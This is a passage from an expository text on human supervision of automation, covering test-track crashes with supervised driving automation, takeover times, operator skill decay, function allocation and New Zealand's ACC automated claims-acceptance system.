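Almost all of those who crashed said afterwards that they had expected the car to act. All 21 were among the 46 drivers who reported high trust that the automation would handle the situation, and none of the 26 who reported low trust crashed. But the drivers gave these ratings after the event, and someone who has just hit an obstacle has a reason to say that the car misled them. Pipkorn and colleagues suggest that drivers who expect the car to brake will let an object grow larger in their view before it alarms them.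 When they realise that the car won't act, it may be too late to steer.

The 28% describes one situation on a test track, so it is not a crash rate for public roads. With only 76 drivers, the true figure for this situation could plausibly lie between about 19% and 39%. The researchers in the back seat may have made participants more attentive than usual, or the test track may have made them feel safe. Everyone who wrote the original paper worked for Volvo Cars, although a carmaker gains little by showing that drivers crash under supervised automation. Even so, these limitations don't easily account for the result. The drivers had instructions, reminders and a clear view, and more than a quarter of them still crashed after half an hour.

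A camera that tracks the driver's eyes would have detected nothing wrong in the last two seconds, because it can measure where drivers are looking but not what they expect the car to do. Gaze over a longer period may reveal more. In *Out-of-the-loop crash prediction*, Tivesten, Victor and colleagues (2019) analysed the whole drive for 54 of the participants. Those who crashed tended to have looked at the road ahead less, kept their gaze unusually fixed on its centre, or responded slowly to reminders. An algorithm that combined all three measures was very good at identifying those who crashed, but it still needs to be tested on drivers whose data were not used to build it. A simple test of whether the driver's eyes are on the road might even rate someone staring blankly at its centre as attentive.

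### Failure rate times miss probability

What matters to the people on the road is how often a failure gets past both the machine and its supervisor. If every uncorrected failure does harm, then

harm rate = machine failure rate × miss probability

The miss probability is the chance that the supervisor fails to notice and correct a given failure. It includes responding too late or in the wrong way. If it stayed constant, a machine that failed a tenth as often would do a tenth of the harm. But it tends to rise as failures become rarer, as in this example, where the miss probabilities are illustrative and do not come from any measurement:

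| Machine fails once in | Failures per 100,000 hours | Supervisor misses | Harms per 100,000 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 hours | 1,000 | 1% | 10 |
| 1,000 hours | 100 | 5% | 5 |
| 10,000 hours | 10 | 80% | 8 |
| 100,000 hours | 1 | 95% | 0.95 |

Between the second and third rows, the machine becomes ten times more reliable, but harm rises from 5 to 8. Harm rises whenever the miss probability grows by a larger factor than the failure rate shrinks. If the supervisor initially misses 5% of failures, making the machine ten times more reliable reduces harm as long as the supervisor then misses fewer than half of the remaining failures.

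The effect has a limit, because a supervisor cannot miss more than 100% of failures. A machine that fails once in 100,000 hours causes at most one harm in that time, even if the supervisor misses every failure. In the third row, a supervisor who misses 80% of failures still prevents two of the ten harms, and is worth having unless needless interventions do more damage than that.

Koopman and Osyk (2019), in *Safety Argument Considerations for Public Road Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, apply the same product to self-driving cars that companies test with a safety driver on board. They divide the car's progress into five regions:

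1. The car fails dangerously every few seconds or so. It does not belong on a public road.
2. It fails fairly often but works most of the time. The supervisor stays alert because the next failure may be only minutes away, so the main risks are a wrong response and, eventually, tiredness.
3. It fails infrequently. The supervisor loses focus, but failures are still common enough to be dangerous.
4. It fails very infrequently and detects most of its own failures. With enough warning, even a rather disengaged driver may be able to cope.
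5. It essentially never fails. The supervisor is there in case this belief is wrong.

The third region is the "valley of degraded supervision". Koopman and Osyk draw one curve for a car that is easier to supervise and one for a car that is harder to supervise. On the curve for the harder one, the car and its supervisor together become less safe than an ordinary driver. Both curves are hypothetical, and nobody has measured where the valley begins or how deep it is, or established whether every system has one.

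If the valley exists, a company should tighten supervision as its test cars improve from the second region to the third. It will be tempted to relax supervision instead, because weeks without an incident make the supervisor look unnecessary.

### The crash in Tempe

On the night of March 18, 2018, one of Uber's test cars struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car had one safety driver. According to the NTSB's report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the car's automated driving system detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, but it never classified her as a pedestrian and did not correctly predict her path.

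The operator was supposed to catch such errors, but she had been looking at her phone on and off throughout the trip and looked up too late to prevent the collision. The investigators concluded that an attentive operator would likely have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. They called her long distraction a typical effect of automation complacency. A camera that tracked her gaze and sounded an alarm when she looked away might well have changed the outcome here, unlike in the crashes on the Volvo test track.

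Uber had a camera pointing at the operator, but its managers rarely reviewed the recordings. Some months before the crash, Uber had also cut the number of people in each car from two to one, which in the NTSB's view made the effect of the company's weak oversight worse. The NTSB named the operator's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause, but listed Uber's inadequate risk assessment, ineffective oversight of operators and lack of measures against complacency as contributing factors.

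Koopman and Osyk warn against relaxing supervision while cars are still making dangerous mistakes, as Uber did. But a single crash is not enough to establish that Uber's cars were in the valley, which would require records of how often they failed and how many of those failures the operators caught.

### What helps the watcher

Driver monitoring has the clearest evidence behind it, but for a limited purpose. Victor and colleagues found that reminders keep drivers' eyes on the road, but the reminders did not prevent the 21 crashes. In *Level 2 Automated Vehicle Safety*, Koopman argues that the monitoring system should manage attention as well as measure it. If the driver does not respond to an alert, the car should drive more cautiously and eventually stop somewhere safe. Inattention would then have a consequence before a crash, although Koopman is arguing from what is known about complacency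 and does not report a trial.

Making people answerable for their performance has had mixed results. In *Accountability and Automation Bias* (2000), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found that volunteers made fewer errors with an automated aid when they knew they would have to account for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions. In an earlier experiment with professional pilots, Mosier and her colleagues found that imposing accountability made no difference. Pilots who already felt accountable checked the automation more and made fewer errors, but this does not show employers how to create that feeling. The operator in Tempe was responsible for safety and had a camera pointing at her, but the recordings were rarely reviewed, so she had little reason to expect anyone to notice the phone.

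Adding a second watcher helps less in experiments than a simple probability calculation suggests. Two people who each miss 30% of failures would both miss only 9% if their misses were independent. But two people who watch the same reliable machine for the same three hours are likely to get bored together, and each may leave the watching to the other. *Automation Bias and Errors* (Skitka, Mosier and colleagues, 2000) compared two-person crews with people working alone. The crews were just as likely to overlook a problem that the automation had failed to report, and just as likely to follow its advice when other instruments contradicted it. A colleague in the Uber car might still have objected to the operator using a phone, a benefit that the experiment did not test. A second watcher, like a person checking a machine, is more useful with different information or a different task.

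Planted errors are more promising where they are safe to use. Airports, for example, insert images of weapons into the X-rays of real bags. The screeners then see weapons more often, and their employer learns how many they miss.

The timing of planted targets seems to matter. In *Low Target Prevalence Is a Stubborn Source of Errors in Visual Search Tasks*, Wolfe, Horowitz and colleagues (2007) tried several ways to make searchers less inclined to answer "no", and most failed. Short bursts of practice with frequent targets and immediate feedback worked, and the benefit lasted through periods when targets were rare. In vigilance experiments, people who started with frequent signals also did better after signals became rare. Searchers in the 2007 experiments missed many targets when only 1% or 2% of pictures contained one, so planting a weapon in every hundredth bag may not be enough to keep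 screeners alert.

Planted errors also let the employer measure the miss probability instead of guessing it. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) proposes treating the quality of oversight as something that can be measured and tested. If a supervisor catches 59 out of 59 planted errors, the employer can be 95% confident that the miss probability is below 5%, because someone who missed 5% would have less than a 5% chance of catching all 59 (0.95^59 ≈ 0.048). If the supervisor misses one, the same claim requires a test with 93 planted errors.

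The figure applies only to errors like the planted ones, and failures that nobody foresaw may be harder to spot. Planted errors also have to be harmless. A hospital could add a wrong dose to a pharmacist's queue if it had a reliable way to remove it, but nobody can block a motorway with a parked car to test whether drivers are paying attention. Drivers have to be tested on a track or in a simulator, where they know that something may be about to happen. *A connectionist model of complacency and adaptive recovery under automation* mentions another way to prevent complacency, which is to hand control back to the operator from time to time, although this changes the operator's job as well as the monitoring.

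Designers can also make it obvious which failures to watch for. Koopman argues that a car that stops at most traffic lights is more dangerous than one that stops at none, because a driver whose car never stops for lights always knows that stopping is their job. He doubts that any driver will be ready to brake when a car that has stopped correctly at 999 stop signs runs the thousandth. By his account, drivers learn a system's limits mainly from how it behaves, so months of experience will influence them more than a warning in the manual.

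Some limits are a matter of degree, such as how thick fog must be before the cameras stop working properly. Koopman thinks the car should detect these limits itself, tell the driver, and hand over control in an orderly way. *Impact of Partially Automated Driving Functions on Forensic Accident Reconstruction*, a simulator study, supports this. It concludes that drivers are generally unsuitable as monitors when they have to recognise a malfunction by comparing the car's behaviour with what it should be doing. It recommends warning drivers before a bend the system may not manage, but notes that they often ignore warnings.

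Nobody appears to have tested clear-cut limits directly against vague ones, but the Volvo experiments suggest that clear-cut limits would have to outweigh what drivers learn from watching the car. Most of the drivers had heard in a classroom that the car might not react to an object in its lane. They then spent half an hour watching it keep a steady distance from the vehicle in front, which may have taught them that it would react.

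## Taking over in time

About half of the Volvo drivers who crashed had begun to steer when they hit the object. They had noticed the problem and chosen a reasonable response but ran out of time.

### The time budget

A takeover is the passage of control from machine to person while the machine is operating. Researchers call the time available for it, from the first sign of trouble to the moment of harm, the time budget. Within it the person has to detect the problem, diagnose it, decide what to do and act. The machine then has to respond, which also takes time. A car needs room to stop, and a hot vessel goes on heating for a while after the cooling water returns. A takeover therefore succeeds only if

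detection + diagnosis + decision + action + machine's response ≤ time before harm

Suppose a Level 3 car travelling at 120 km/h is seven seconds from a broken-down lorry when it asks its driver to take over. The car covers 33.3 metres a second, so the lorry is 233 metres away. The driver, who is on the phone, needs 0.7 seconds to hear the request and look up, 1.3 to see that the lorry is not moving, 0.7 to decide to brake and 1.0 to get her foot on the pedal, 3.7 seconds in all. By then the lorry is 110 metres away. Emergency braking at 8 m/s² stops the car in 69 metres, about 40 metres short of the lorry.

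The four times are invented, but their total is realistic. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, a review of 100 articles by Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2026), lists an experiment by Körber and colleagues that used the same speed and the same seven seconds. Young drivers who were talking on the phone in dense traffic took 3.66 seconds on average (standard deviation 1.24 seconds).

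The average driver stops in time, but what about the others? A car at speed v that brakes at a steady rate a uses up v/2a of the time budget, so the latest moment to start braking is

time budget − v/2a = 7 − 33.3/(2 × 8) ≈ 4.9 seconds

If takeover times follow a log-normal distribution, as reaction times usually do, with a long tail of slow responses, about 14% of these drivers would start braking too late to stop. A driver who started after six seconds would hit the lorry at more than 85 km/h. If the drivers braked at 5 m/s², which is still hard, they would have to start within 3.7 seconds, and about 43% would not. Some could steer round the lorry instead, though dense traffic makes that harder.

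People in a plant usually have longer to take over, but they also have more to do. Suppose the pump that cools a chemical reactor fails and the temperature rises by 2°C a minute. The alarm sounds at 90°C and the contents start to decompose at 130°C, so the operator has 20 minutes. He takes two minutes to pick out this alarm from several others, eight to work out that the pump has failed and not the thermometer, three to consult a senior colleague, and four to have somebody open a bypass valve by hand. The cooling water then takes five minutes to stop the rise, which brings the total to 22 minutes, two more than he has.

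These figures are also invented, but the calculation shows where the designer could gain time. A motor on the valve would save most of the four minutes. Setting the alarm at 80°C would add five minutes but cause more false alarms. Urging the operator to hurry would mostly shorten the diagnosis, for which eight minutes may already be too few. Bainbridge notes that people who control a plant by hand may come in a quarter to half an hour before their shift starts, to get a feel for what the process is doing. In that time they form predictions and decisions about the process that they can draw on later. An operator who takes over from an automatic system without that preparation has to act on minimal information or use some of the available time to find out what is going on.

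### How long drivers take

*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) collected 520 average takeover times from 129 experiments with 4,556 participants. Takeover time was the time from the request, or from the critical event if there was no request, to the driver's intervention. The averages ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, with a mean of 2.72 seconds.

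Much of that range comes from what the experimenters asked people to do. In one experiment participants had to brake when a red stop sign appeared, and did so after 0.87 seconds. The slowest average came from an experiment with a 60-second countdown, in which nobody had a reason to rush. Zhang and colleagues therefore also compared conditions within the same experiment:

| Change in conditions | Effect on average takeover time |
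|---|---|
| More time available | +1.35 s |
| Driver holds a device | +1.33 s |
| Driver's eyes closed beforehand | +1.19 s |
| Driver does a visual task hands-free | +0.29 s |
| Request given, instead of none | −0.58 s |
| Second takeover, instead of first | −1.00 s |
| Request by sound or vibration, instead of by a visual signal only | −1.41 s |

The figures for closed eyes and for sound or vibration each rest on five or fewer studies. Someone watching a film on a mounted screen takes over almost as quickly as someone doing nothing, but someone holding a phone has to put it down first. Zhang and colleagues recommend that drivers not use handheld devices where a takeover may be urgent. They found no clear effect of age.

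The first row shows longer takeover times when the obstacle is further away, which slower reflexes can't explain. Zhang and colleagues distinguish between drivers' ability to respond quickly and their motivation to do so. Given more time, people check their mirrors and adjust their seating position before they take the wheel. Takeover time can therefore be long because the driver is careful or short because the situation is an emergency. A newer review of 51 studies by Marios Sekadakis and George Yannis, summarised by the Athens road-safety observatory NRSO, links shorter takeover times to harsher acceleration in both directions and more variable lane-keeping.

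A manufacturer trying to cut takeover times may therefore be pursuing the wrong goal. Zhang and colleagues favour sensors with a longer range and drivers who have practised over another kind of warning signal.

They also say that their averages cannot establish how much time is safe, because crashes come from extreme cases, such as a driver who has fallen asleep. The averages leave out participants who never responded, which makes people look quicker than they were. Only five of the 129 experiments used a real car. This may matter, since Liang and colleagues calculated an average of 1.14 seconds for 1,143 real-car takeovers that four manufacturers had reported.

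### Designing for the slow driver

In *Take-over time in highly automated vehicles* (2017), Eriksson and Stanton studied takeovers without time pressure, such as a planned exit from a motorway. Twenty-six drivers either read a newspaper or monitored the system until it asked them to resume control. The drivers needed between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds to do so, according to the University of Southampton's *‘Takeover time’ in driverless cars crucial to safety* (2017). At 120 km/h, a car travels more than 850 metres in 25.7 seconds.

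The slowest driver had no reason to hurry and might have been much faster in an emergency. But the car cannot predict that, and Eriksson and Stanton argue that designers should plan for the range of takeover times, not the average. Drivers who had another task were slower and varied more. Zhang and colleagues found the same pattern across experiments. The average and the standard deviation rose together (a correlation of 0.82), so whatever slows the typical driver also tends to lengthen the slowest takeovers.

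The studies that Liang and colleagues tabulate recommend that the car give drivers 5 to 15 seconds' notice. Seven seconds is a common choice, although one of the first studies to test it found that drivers still had a poor grasp of the situation. Across the tabulated studies, drivers typically make their first deliberate movement of the wheel or pedal after 2.65 seconds, about six seconds before the recommended time runs out. Most of the recommended time is therefore for what comes after that movement.

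Researchers disagree partly because they use different standards. Some look at whether the car crashed, others at whether the driver felt comfortable, and in one study older people preferred 45 seconds to 15. Another reason is the car's speed. The review cites a finding that seven seconds suits a car travelling at 100 to 130 km/h but is too long at 80. Drivers may mistake a very early request for a false alarm and ignore it.

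Liang and colleagues conclude that no fixed budget can suit everyone, and propose one that adapts:

time budget = predicted takeover time + buffer

The car would predict the takeover time from factors such as traffic density, whether the driver's hands are on the wheel and where the driver is looking. The buffer covers errors in the prediction and gives the driver time to carry out the manoeuvre. One experiment compared buffers of three, four, five and six seconds, and found that four seconds was the shortest that kept collisions below the researchers' limit.

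This is better than giving a driver who is reading a newspaper the same seven seconds as one who is already watching the road. But predictions will be least reliable for the slowest responses, which matter most, and the car can give a longer warning only if it detects the problem earlier. To give fifteen seconds' warning at 120 km/h, it must detect the problem 500 metres ahead. It can do that for the end of a mapped motorway, but hardly for a tyre that has just fallen off a trailer. The car could also slow down as soon as it asks the driver to take over, which gives the driver more time over the same distance and doesn't depend on predicting how the driver will respond.

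### Warning drivers before the hazard appears

*The automation effect* (Pipkorn, 2020), a thesis at Chalmers University of Technology, compares two test-track experiments. In one, the Volvo experiment with the garbage bag and the inflatable car, nothing prompted the drivers to act and 28% of them crashed (the thesis rounds this to a third).

In the other experiment, 17 drivers did not have to supervise the car. They took their hands off the wheel and played a game on a mounted tablet while the car followed another vehicle. Then the car prompted them to take over. Five or six seconds later, the vehicle in front changed lanes and revealed a zone of roadwork cones. Every driver had resumed control, and nobody hit a cone. They also drove through the zone much as they did when they had driven by hand the whole time.

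The people who had been playing a game did better than the people who had been watching the road, which seems strange at first. The 17 drivers are a small sample, but luck is an unlikely explanation. If each had a 28% chance of a collision, all 17 would avoid one only about four times in a thousand.

The experiments differed in more than the request, however:

- The drivers in the first experiment were responsible for the driving throughout and had to work out for themselves that the car would not react. The others knew that the car was in charge until it told them otherwise.
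- The cones were a milder hazard than an object in the middle of the lane.
- Each of the 17 drivers met the cones three times: once while driving manually, once after a short period of automation and once after a longer one. The bag or the inflatable car came as a surprise.
- The first group had supervised for 30 minutes. The second group's automated drives lasted less than 15.

Pipkorn says further research has to separate the effects of these differences. Familiarity could account for some of the improvement, since people in the experiments that Zhang and colleagues compared took over about a second faster the second time.

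The timing of the takeover request deserves the most attention from designers. In many earlier simulator studies, the request and the hazard arrived together. Drivers using automation had to put down whatever they were holding, find the wheel and switch the system off while the gap to the hazard was closing, whereas manual drivers could react at once. Some of the delay in the automation group's late, abrupt steering was the time it took to get their hands back on the wheel, but researchers could easily blame it on automation dulling the drivers' minds. Pipkorn's 17 drivers could put things down, take the wheel and switch the system off before there was anything to avoid.

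But the car can warn of a hazard in advance only if it has detected the hazard or can detect that it is reaching the limits of its abilities. It could do that with roadworks. In the first experiment, by design, the car did not react to the object and gave no sign that anything was wrong, and a louder chime would not fix that. The comparison therefore supports relieving drivers of supervision only once the car can reliably recognise the situations it cannot handle, and it does not justify telling drivers of today's Level 2 cars to play games.

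A driver may not respond even to a well-timed request to take over. Pipkorn describes a draft United Nations regulation from 2020 for low-speed automated lane-keeping. The car would wait at least ten seconds after the request and, if the driver had not responded, start a manoeuvre to minimise the risk. An attentive driver would have time to respond, and the car would still act if the driver were asleep.

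### The seconds after the driver takes control

Experimenters usually stop timing a takeover when the driver brakes or steers, but the danger may still be growing at that point. Wang and Zhou (2026), in *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving*, collected 16,446 takeovers by 364 drivers of cars with Level 2 systems on real roads. They excluded those in which the driver was turning, changing lanes or stopping at a light, which left 6,206.

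The main measure was time-to-collision, the gap to the vehicle ahead divided by the speed at which the gap is closing. A car 30 metres behind another and gaining on it at 10 metres a second has a time-to-collision of three seconds. In 2,031 takeovers, the car was still closing on the vehicle ahead when the system disengaged. In 78.5% of these, time-to-collision fell lower in the next five seconds than at any point in the previous five. When drivers braked, average time-to-collision reached its lowest point about 1.2 seconds after the system switched off.

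Simple mechanics explains much of this. With gap s, closing speed c and braking b relative to the vehicle ahead, time-to-collision changes at the rate

−1 + s × b / c²

It therefore keeps falling until b exceeds c²/s. In the example, that is 100/30, or 3.3 m/s², and a driver's braking takes a moment to reach that level. The gap keeps shrinking for longer, until the two cars are travelling at the same speed.

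The result doesn't show that these takeovers made things worse, because drivers tend to intervene when a gap is closing and nobody knows what the system would have done if they had waited. Most of the takeovers were also far from a crash, and the median lowest time-to-collision afterwards was 8.7 seconds. But Wang and Zhou reviewed 749 safety-critical cases, and the most common type, at 43%, was a car rapidly approaching another in its path. In 40% of these, time-to-collision after the takeover fell below two seconds. The median driver's hardest braking was 3.3 m/s², and only 17% exceeded 5 m/s². Many of them may not have needed to brake harder, but a designer whose calculation relies on 8 m/s² is assuming harder braking than drivers usually apply.

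Wang and Zhou then fitted a model to the way people braked after taking over. It relates braking to "looming", the closing speed divided by the gap, which is the inverse of time-to-collision:

braking = 3.21 × speed^0.74 × gap^(−0.22) × looming

with a delay of about a third of a second. For a car travelling at 20 m/s (72 km/h) in the example above, this gives about 4.6 m/s², enough to make time-to-collision rise again.

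They used the model to estimate what a typical driver would have done in the last second before each takeover. Drivers were more likely to intervene when the car was closing faster than the model predicted it would with a person driving. Each additional 0.01 per second of looming above the prediction went with about 20% higher odds that the system would disengage in the next quarter of a second. The measure improved the prediction of takeovers only slightly, and it cannot show what any driver was thinking. But it fits a plausible account in which drivers wait for the car to brake, see that it is braking later than they would, and step in after using up part of their time budget.

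For this reason Wang and Zhou want safety systems to keep assessing the gap after the driver has taken control. Cars already have systems that strengthen a driver's braking when it is too weak to avoid a collision, and a driver may need one in the first seconds after a takeover.

### Skills that fade without use

All these drivers still drove regularly by hand. Someone who has watched an automatic system for years may no longer be able to take over well, even with plenty of time. Bainbridge starts by comparing an experienced plant operator with a beginner. When moving a process to a new level, the experienced operator makes as few adjustments as possible and the output gets there quickly and smoothly, while the beginner overshoots, corrects, and overshoots in the other direction.

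An expert operator knows in advance how the process will respond, so he makes the right adjustment and leaves it alone. Bainbridge argues that without practice, operators lose their sense of how much to adjust and when. They then have to make a change, wait to see what happens and make another, which takes longer and adds work when they have least time for it. A takeover also usually means that something is already wrong with the process, so it may call for unusual actions. Bainbridge concludes that the person taking over needs to be more skilled and less burdened than average, but that automation tends to produce the opposite.

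Knowledge also becomes harder to recall when people rarely use it. An operator who meets an unfamiliar fault has to work out a new strategy from what he knows about the process. He gained that knowledge by trying things and seeing the results, and classroom teaching without practical exercises is a poor substitute. Bainbridge reports a concern that the automated plants of her day were "riding on" the skills of former manual operators, which the next generation would lack because they would never have controlled the process by hand.

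The studies she cites on manual control compare experienced people with inexperienced ones, so they show what skill an operator could lose but not how quickly. In Pipkorn's experiment, drivers handled the cones about as well after automation as without it, but a quarter of an hour is far too short for a skill to decay.

Bainbridge's first remedy is to let operators control the process by hand for a short period in every shift. This keeps up their manual skill and should also refresh their sense of how the process behaves. She expected some managers to find the idea laughable, and said those managers must provide simulators instead.

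The type of simulator needed depends on the skill being taught. A very primitive one can teach how a process behaves in general, and still pictures of a control panel are enough for teaching operators to recognise faults from steady readings. To learn to recognise faults from changes over time, operators need a simulator that shows the readings changing. Training fast and accurate reactions requires a high-fidelity simulator, which Bainbridge considers a necessary cost wherever the safety of the process depends on such reactions.

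A simulator cannot reproduce a fault that nobody has thought of, and it may misrepresent one that engineers have predicted but never seen, because they don't know how the process would behave. Bainbridge therefore recommends teaching general strategies. A trainer can choose a rare event the trainees have not met and let them practise working out what to do from the information they have. This is closer to a real emergency than rehearsing a written procedure.

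Operators whose plant raises alarms all day get much of this practice in normal work, but those who almost never have to intervene get almost none. The most successful automation may therefore require the most spending on training, which may be hard to accept for a company that bought it to save on skilled staff. Ordinary motorists are in a worse position because no employer sends them to a simulator, and they may have to take over urgently on the road without ever having practised it.

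### Matching the response to the speed of the failure

Bainbridge used these limits to set a rule for whether a person or a machine should respond to a failure when no simple, cheap automatic shutdown is available.

Manual shutdown is usable if the process can safely be left for several minutes while the operator works out what is happening. The chemical reactor, with its 20 minutes, meets this condition provided that somebody adds up the time the steps take and finds that they fit. In the invented example they did not fit, so a plant with that valve would need a faster remedy or an automatic one.

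With less time than that, an operator may still be able to "buy time" with a response practised so often that it needs little thought. Bainbridge says this requires frequent practice on a high-fidelity simulator, and engineers who understand the possible failures well enough to ensure that the practised responses cover every category of failure. If the response takes more actions than a person can fit into the time, the system has to perform some automatically and leave the rest to a highly practised operator. Unlike a company training its control-room staff, a carmaker cannot meet these conditions for its customers.

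Some failures, such as Bainbridge's example of one in a pressurised-water nuclear reactor, do their damage within a few seconds and without warning. Even an operator who had been controlling the process by hand could not help, because nothing he knew about its recent state would have helped him anticipate the failure. Better training or closer attention would not give him time to respond, so Bainbridge argues that engineers should not build such a process without a reliable automatic response if its failure would be unacceptable.

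## Dividing the work between people and machines

Engineers use the term function allocation for deciding which parts of a task go to people and which go to machines. This decision comes before the question of whether someone can take over in time, because a designer who asks that question has already given the machine most of the work. A good allocation can spare people a supervisory job that they couldn't do even with training.

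### From a list of strengths to levels of automation

While preparing for a national air traffic control system in 1951, a US National Research Council committee led by the psychologist Paul Fitts listed what people and machines each do better. *Man versus Machine or Man + Machine?* (Cummings, 2014) reproduces the list. Machines are better at speed, consistent repetition and exact recall, while people are better at coping with variation and using what they remember in new ways. The obvious use of such a list is to give each part of a task to whichever does it better.

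Some entries are out of date. The list rates machines as poor at recognising patterns, which is no longer true of many kinds of image. But an up-to-date list would have the same two problems. The first, which Bainbridge raised, is that designers choose the machine's tasks with care and leave the operator whatever remains. The second is that automating one part of a job changes the other parts. Dekker and Woods (2002), in *MABA-MABA or Abracadabra?*, whose title mocks the formula "men are better at, machines are better at", argue that a machine never simply takes a person's place, but creates new work and new ways to fail. Cummings gives an example, although she uses it to make a different point. Self-driving trucks in mines follow their routes so exactly that they wear ruts in the road. Human drivers struggle with the ruts, so engineers have to program some variation into the trucks.

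Cummings would divide the work by how uncertain the situation is. Keeping an aircraft on its heading is a skill guided by constant feedback, and a machine with reliable sensors does it better than a pilot. Following a procedure when an engine light comes on is also fairly easy to automate, if the machine can tell which procedure applies. Deciding to land an airliner on the Hudson River in 2009 took the captain's knowledge and experience, though the flight controls helped by trimming the aircraft and computing its best gliding speed. This approach is more useful than a list of human and machine strengths, but it gives designers no way to measure how much uncertainty is too much to automate.

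Researchers also wanted to describe decisions that a person and a computer share. The best-known scale has ten levels. At level 1 the person does everything, and at level 10 the computer acts and ignores the person. At level 5 the computer carries out its suggestion if the person approves, and at level 6 it gives the person a limited time to veto the suggestion before it acts. Patriot's semi-automatic mode is roughly level 5 and its automatic mode roughly level 6.

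*A Model for Types and Levels of Human Interaction with Automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) applies the scale of automation levels separately to four stages of a task: gathering information, analysing it, deciding and acting. An air traffic controller's display might collect radar returns and predict conflicts automatically (high automation in the first two stages) but leave the controller to choose which aircraft turns. Rating the whole system "level 4" would not show that its stages are automated to different degrees.

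### What people lose at the higher levels

The stage of work that is automated affects how well people perform when the machine fails. Onnasch, Wickens and colleagues (2014) pooled 18 experiments in *Human Performance Consequences of Stages and Levels of Automation*. With more automation, people did better and had less to do while the machine worked, but when it failed they did worse and were less aware of what was going on. These losses were most likely when the automation selected actions as well as analysing information.

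That suggests letting the machine gather and analyse information and leaving the choice to a person. But automating the choice as well brings a benefit during every hour of normal running and does harm only when the machine fails, so the best division also depends on how often it fails. As an invented example, suppose that automating the choice prevents one minor accident every 100 hours but makes each failure worse by the equivalent of 50 minor accidents. If the machine fails once in 1,000 hours, the change prevents 10 accidents over that period and adds the equivalent of 50. If it fails once in 10,000 hours, the change prevents 100 and adds the equivalent of 50. The operators of a plant that cannot tolerate even one failure would not trade off accidents in this way.

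Mica Endsley has long argued for intermediate levels of automation that keep people involved. In *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation* (1995), she and Kiris studied people who made navigation decisions with the help of a computer adviser that later failed. People who understood the situation less well were slower to decide after the failure, and having more control over the earlier decisions helped people keep their understanding. Endsley and Kiris attribute the loss of understanding mostly to people passively receiving answers instead of actively working them out.

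If they are right, the person's share has to include some of the thinking. The Volvo drivers who had to keep their hands on the wheel were involved only physically, and they crashed about as often as the others. But checking a computer while still making the decisions can lower performance, as in the Ephrath study.

### Weak tools, split tasks or a longer wait

The researchers who divided the supervisor's difficulties into four problems doubt that anyone can stop people trusting a machine that nearly always works. For high-stakes decisions, they see three ways to avoid this problem. A designer can use a tool with flaws so obvious that nobody will trust it blindly, split the task so that the person has real work to do and the machine does its part unsupervised, or wait to use the machine until it is better than a proficient human. These options can be combined. At an airport, a gate may check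 passports automatically while officers and sniffer dogs handle everything else.

Supporters of using weak tools to reduce excessive trust have in mind tools that add something the person lacks, such as a statistical estimate drawn from thousands of earlier cases. There is some evidence for this, as combinations of people and AI did best in experiments where the person was better than the AI.

A weak tool doesn't reliably keep people alert. In a 1992 flight simulation, one computer caught 9 of the 16 faults in every block. Volunteers monitored it no better than one that caught 14, as long as its performance stayed constant. People can also discount a tool only if they know it is weak, and a judge who sees a defendant's risk score may not learn for years, if ever, whether it was right. Tools also improve. A team that was rightly sceptical of version one may keep the same checking procedure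 for version five, when nobody is really checking any more. Choosing a weak tool therefore avoids the problem only where its errors are frequent, visible and quickly discovered.

Splitting the task looks more promising, and the same researchers offer six principles for doing it:

- Each part of the decision clearly belongs to either the person or the machine.
- Each part goes to the side that does it better, and the person does not interfere with the machine's part.
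- Control can pass back and forth where both sides are competent.
- Users can adapt the system as their needs change.
- New tools fit in with existing working practices, even old-fashioned ones.
- The weight of each principle depends on the setting.

Under the rule against interfering, in many cases the person would not even see the machine's output. The reason for the rule is that a less accurate person who overrules the machine mostly adds errors. But the rule also removes the last check, so it is acceptable only if somebody has shown beforehand that the machine can do its part alone. If the machine is good but not good enough to work alone, somebody still has to watch it, and that person now has other work to do, like the volunteers in the flight simulation.

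Passing control back and forth keeps people's skills in practice, but it is hard to reconcile with a strict separation of work, and every handover takes time. The last principle leaves designers to resolve such conflicts themselves, so the list is more useful for identifying design questions than for answering them.

### A claims system that can only say yes

The researchers' main example comes from New Zealand's Accident Compensation Corporation (ACC), which covers everyone in the country for accidental injuries, regardless of fault. Before 2018, its staff processed every claim by hand. According to an ACC privacy assessment, about 69 staff handled about 8,000 claims a day. That is about 116 claims each, or roughly four minutes per claim. Staff accepted about 96% of the claims.

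ACC (2018) explained the replacement in a technical summary. A claim goes through these steps:

1. Fixed rules pick out special types, such as dental injuries, and send them to specialist teams.
2. A statistical model estimates the probability that ACC would accept the claim. It adds up points for the diagnosis, which counts for more than everything else together, and for such things as the delay in lodging the claim, the place of the accident and the record of the clinic that sent it in.
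3. If the probability is above a threshold, the system accepts the claim.
4. If it is just below, a second model estimates how complex and costly the claim will be, and the system accepts the cheap ones because a closer look would not be worth the money.
5. Everything else goes to a member of staff.

The system cannot decline a claim. If a form lists a sprained ankle and alcohol poisoning, the whole form goes to staff because one diagnosis scores too low. For a diagnosis with fewer than 30 past claims, the developers set the points to −1234.5, which no other factor can offset, so that a person always decides.

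Allowing the system only to accept claims does more for safety than the statistics do. A wrong refusal could leave an injured person without treatment, while a wrong acceptance costs ACC some money, and ACC can revisit it when new information arrives. The system therefore acts alone only where its mistakes cost little and can be reversed. This protection is incomplete because claims sent to staff take longer, and staff who know the system held a claim may be more suspicious of it from the start.

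The New Zealand Government's *Improving welfare system efficiency* (2026) announced a law that allows welfare decisions to be automated where they are straightforward and need no discretion. This test does not depend on whether an error would help or harm the recipient, and a straightforward decision to stop a payment can do a lot of harm if the ministry has the wrong address or income on file.

### What became of it

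According to an internal review from October 2019, which ACC (2022) released after an information request, the system took 1.18 million claims from lodgement to acceptance in its first year. The share of claims approved within an hour rose from under 20% to 65%. But the average wait for a simple approval fell only from 14 hours to about 12.5, presumably because the slow cases did not get faster.

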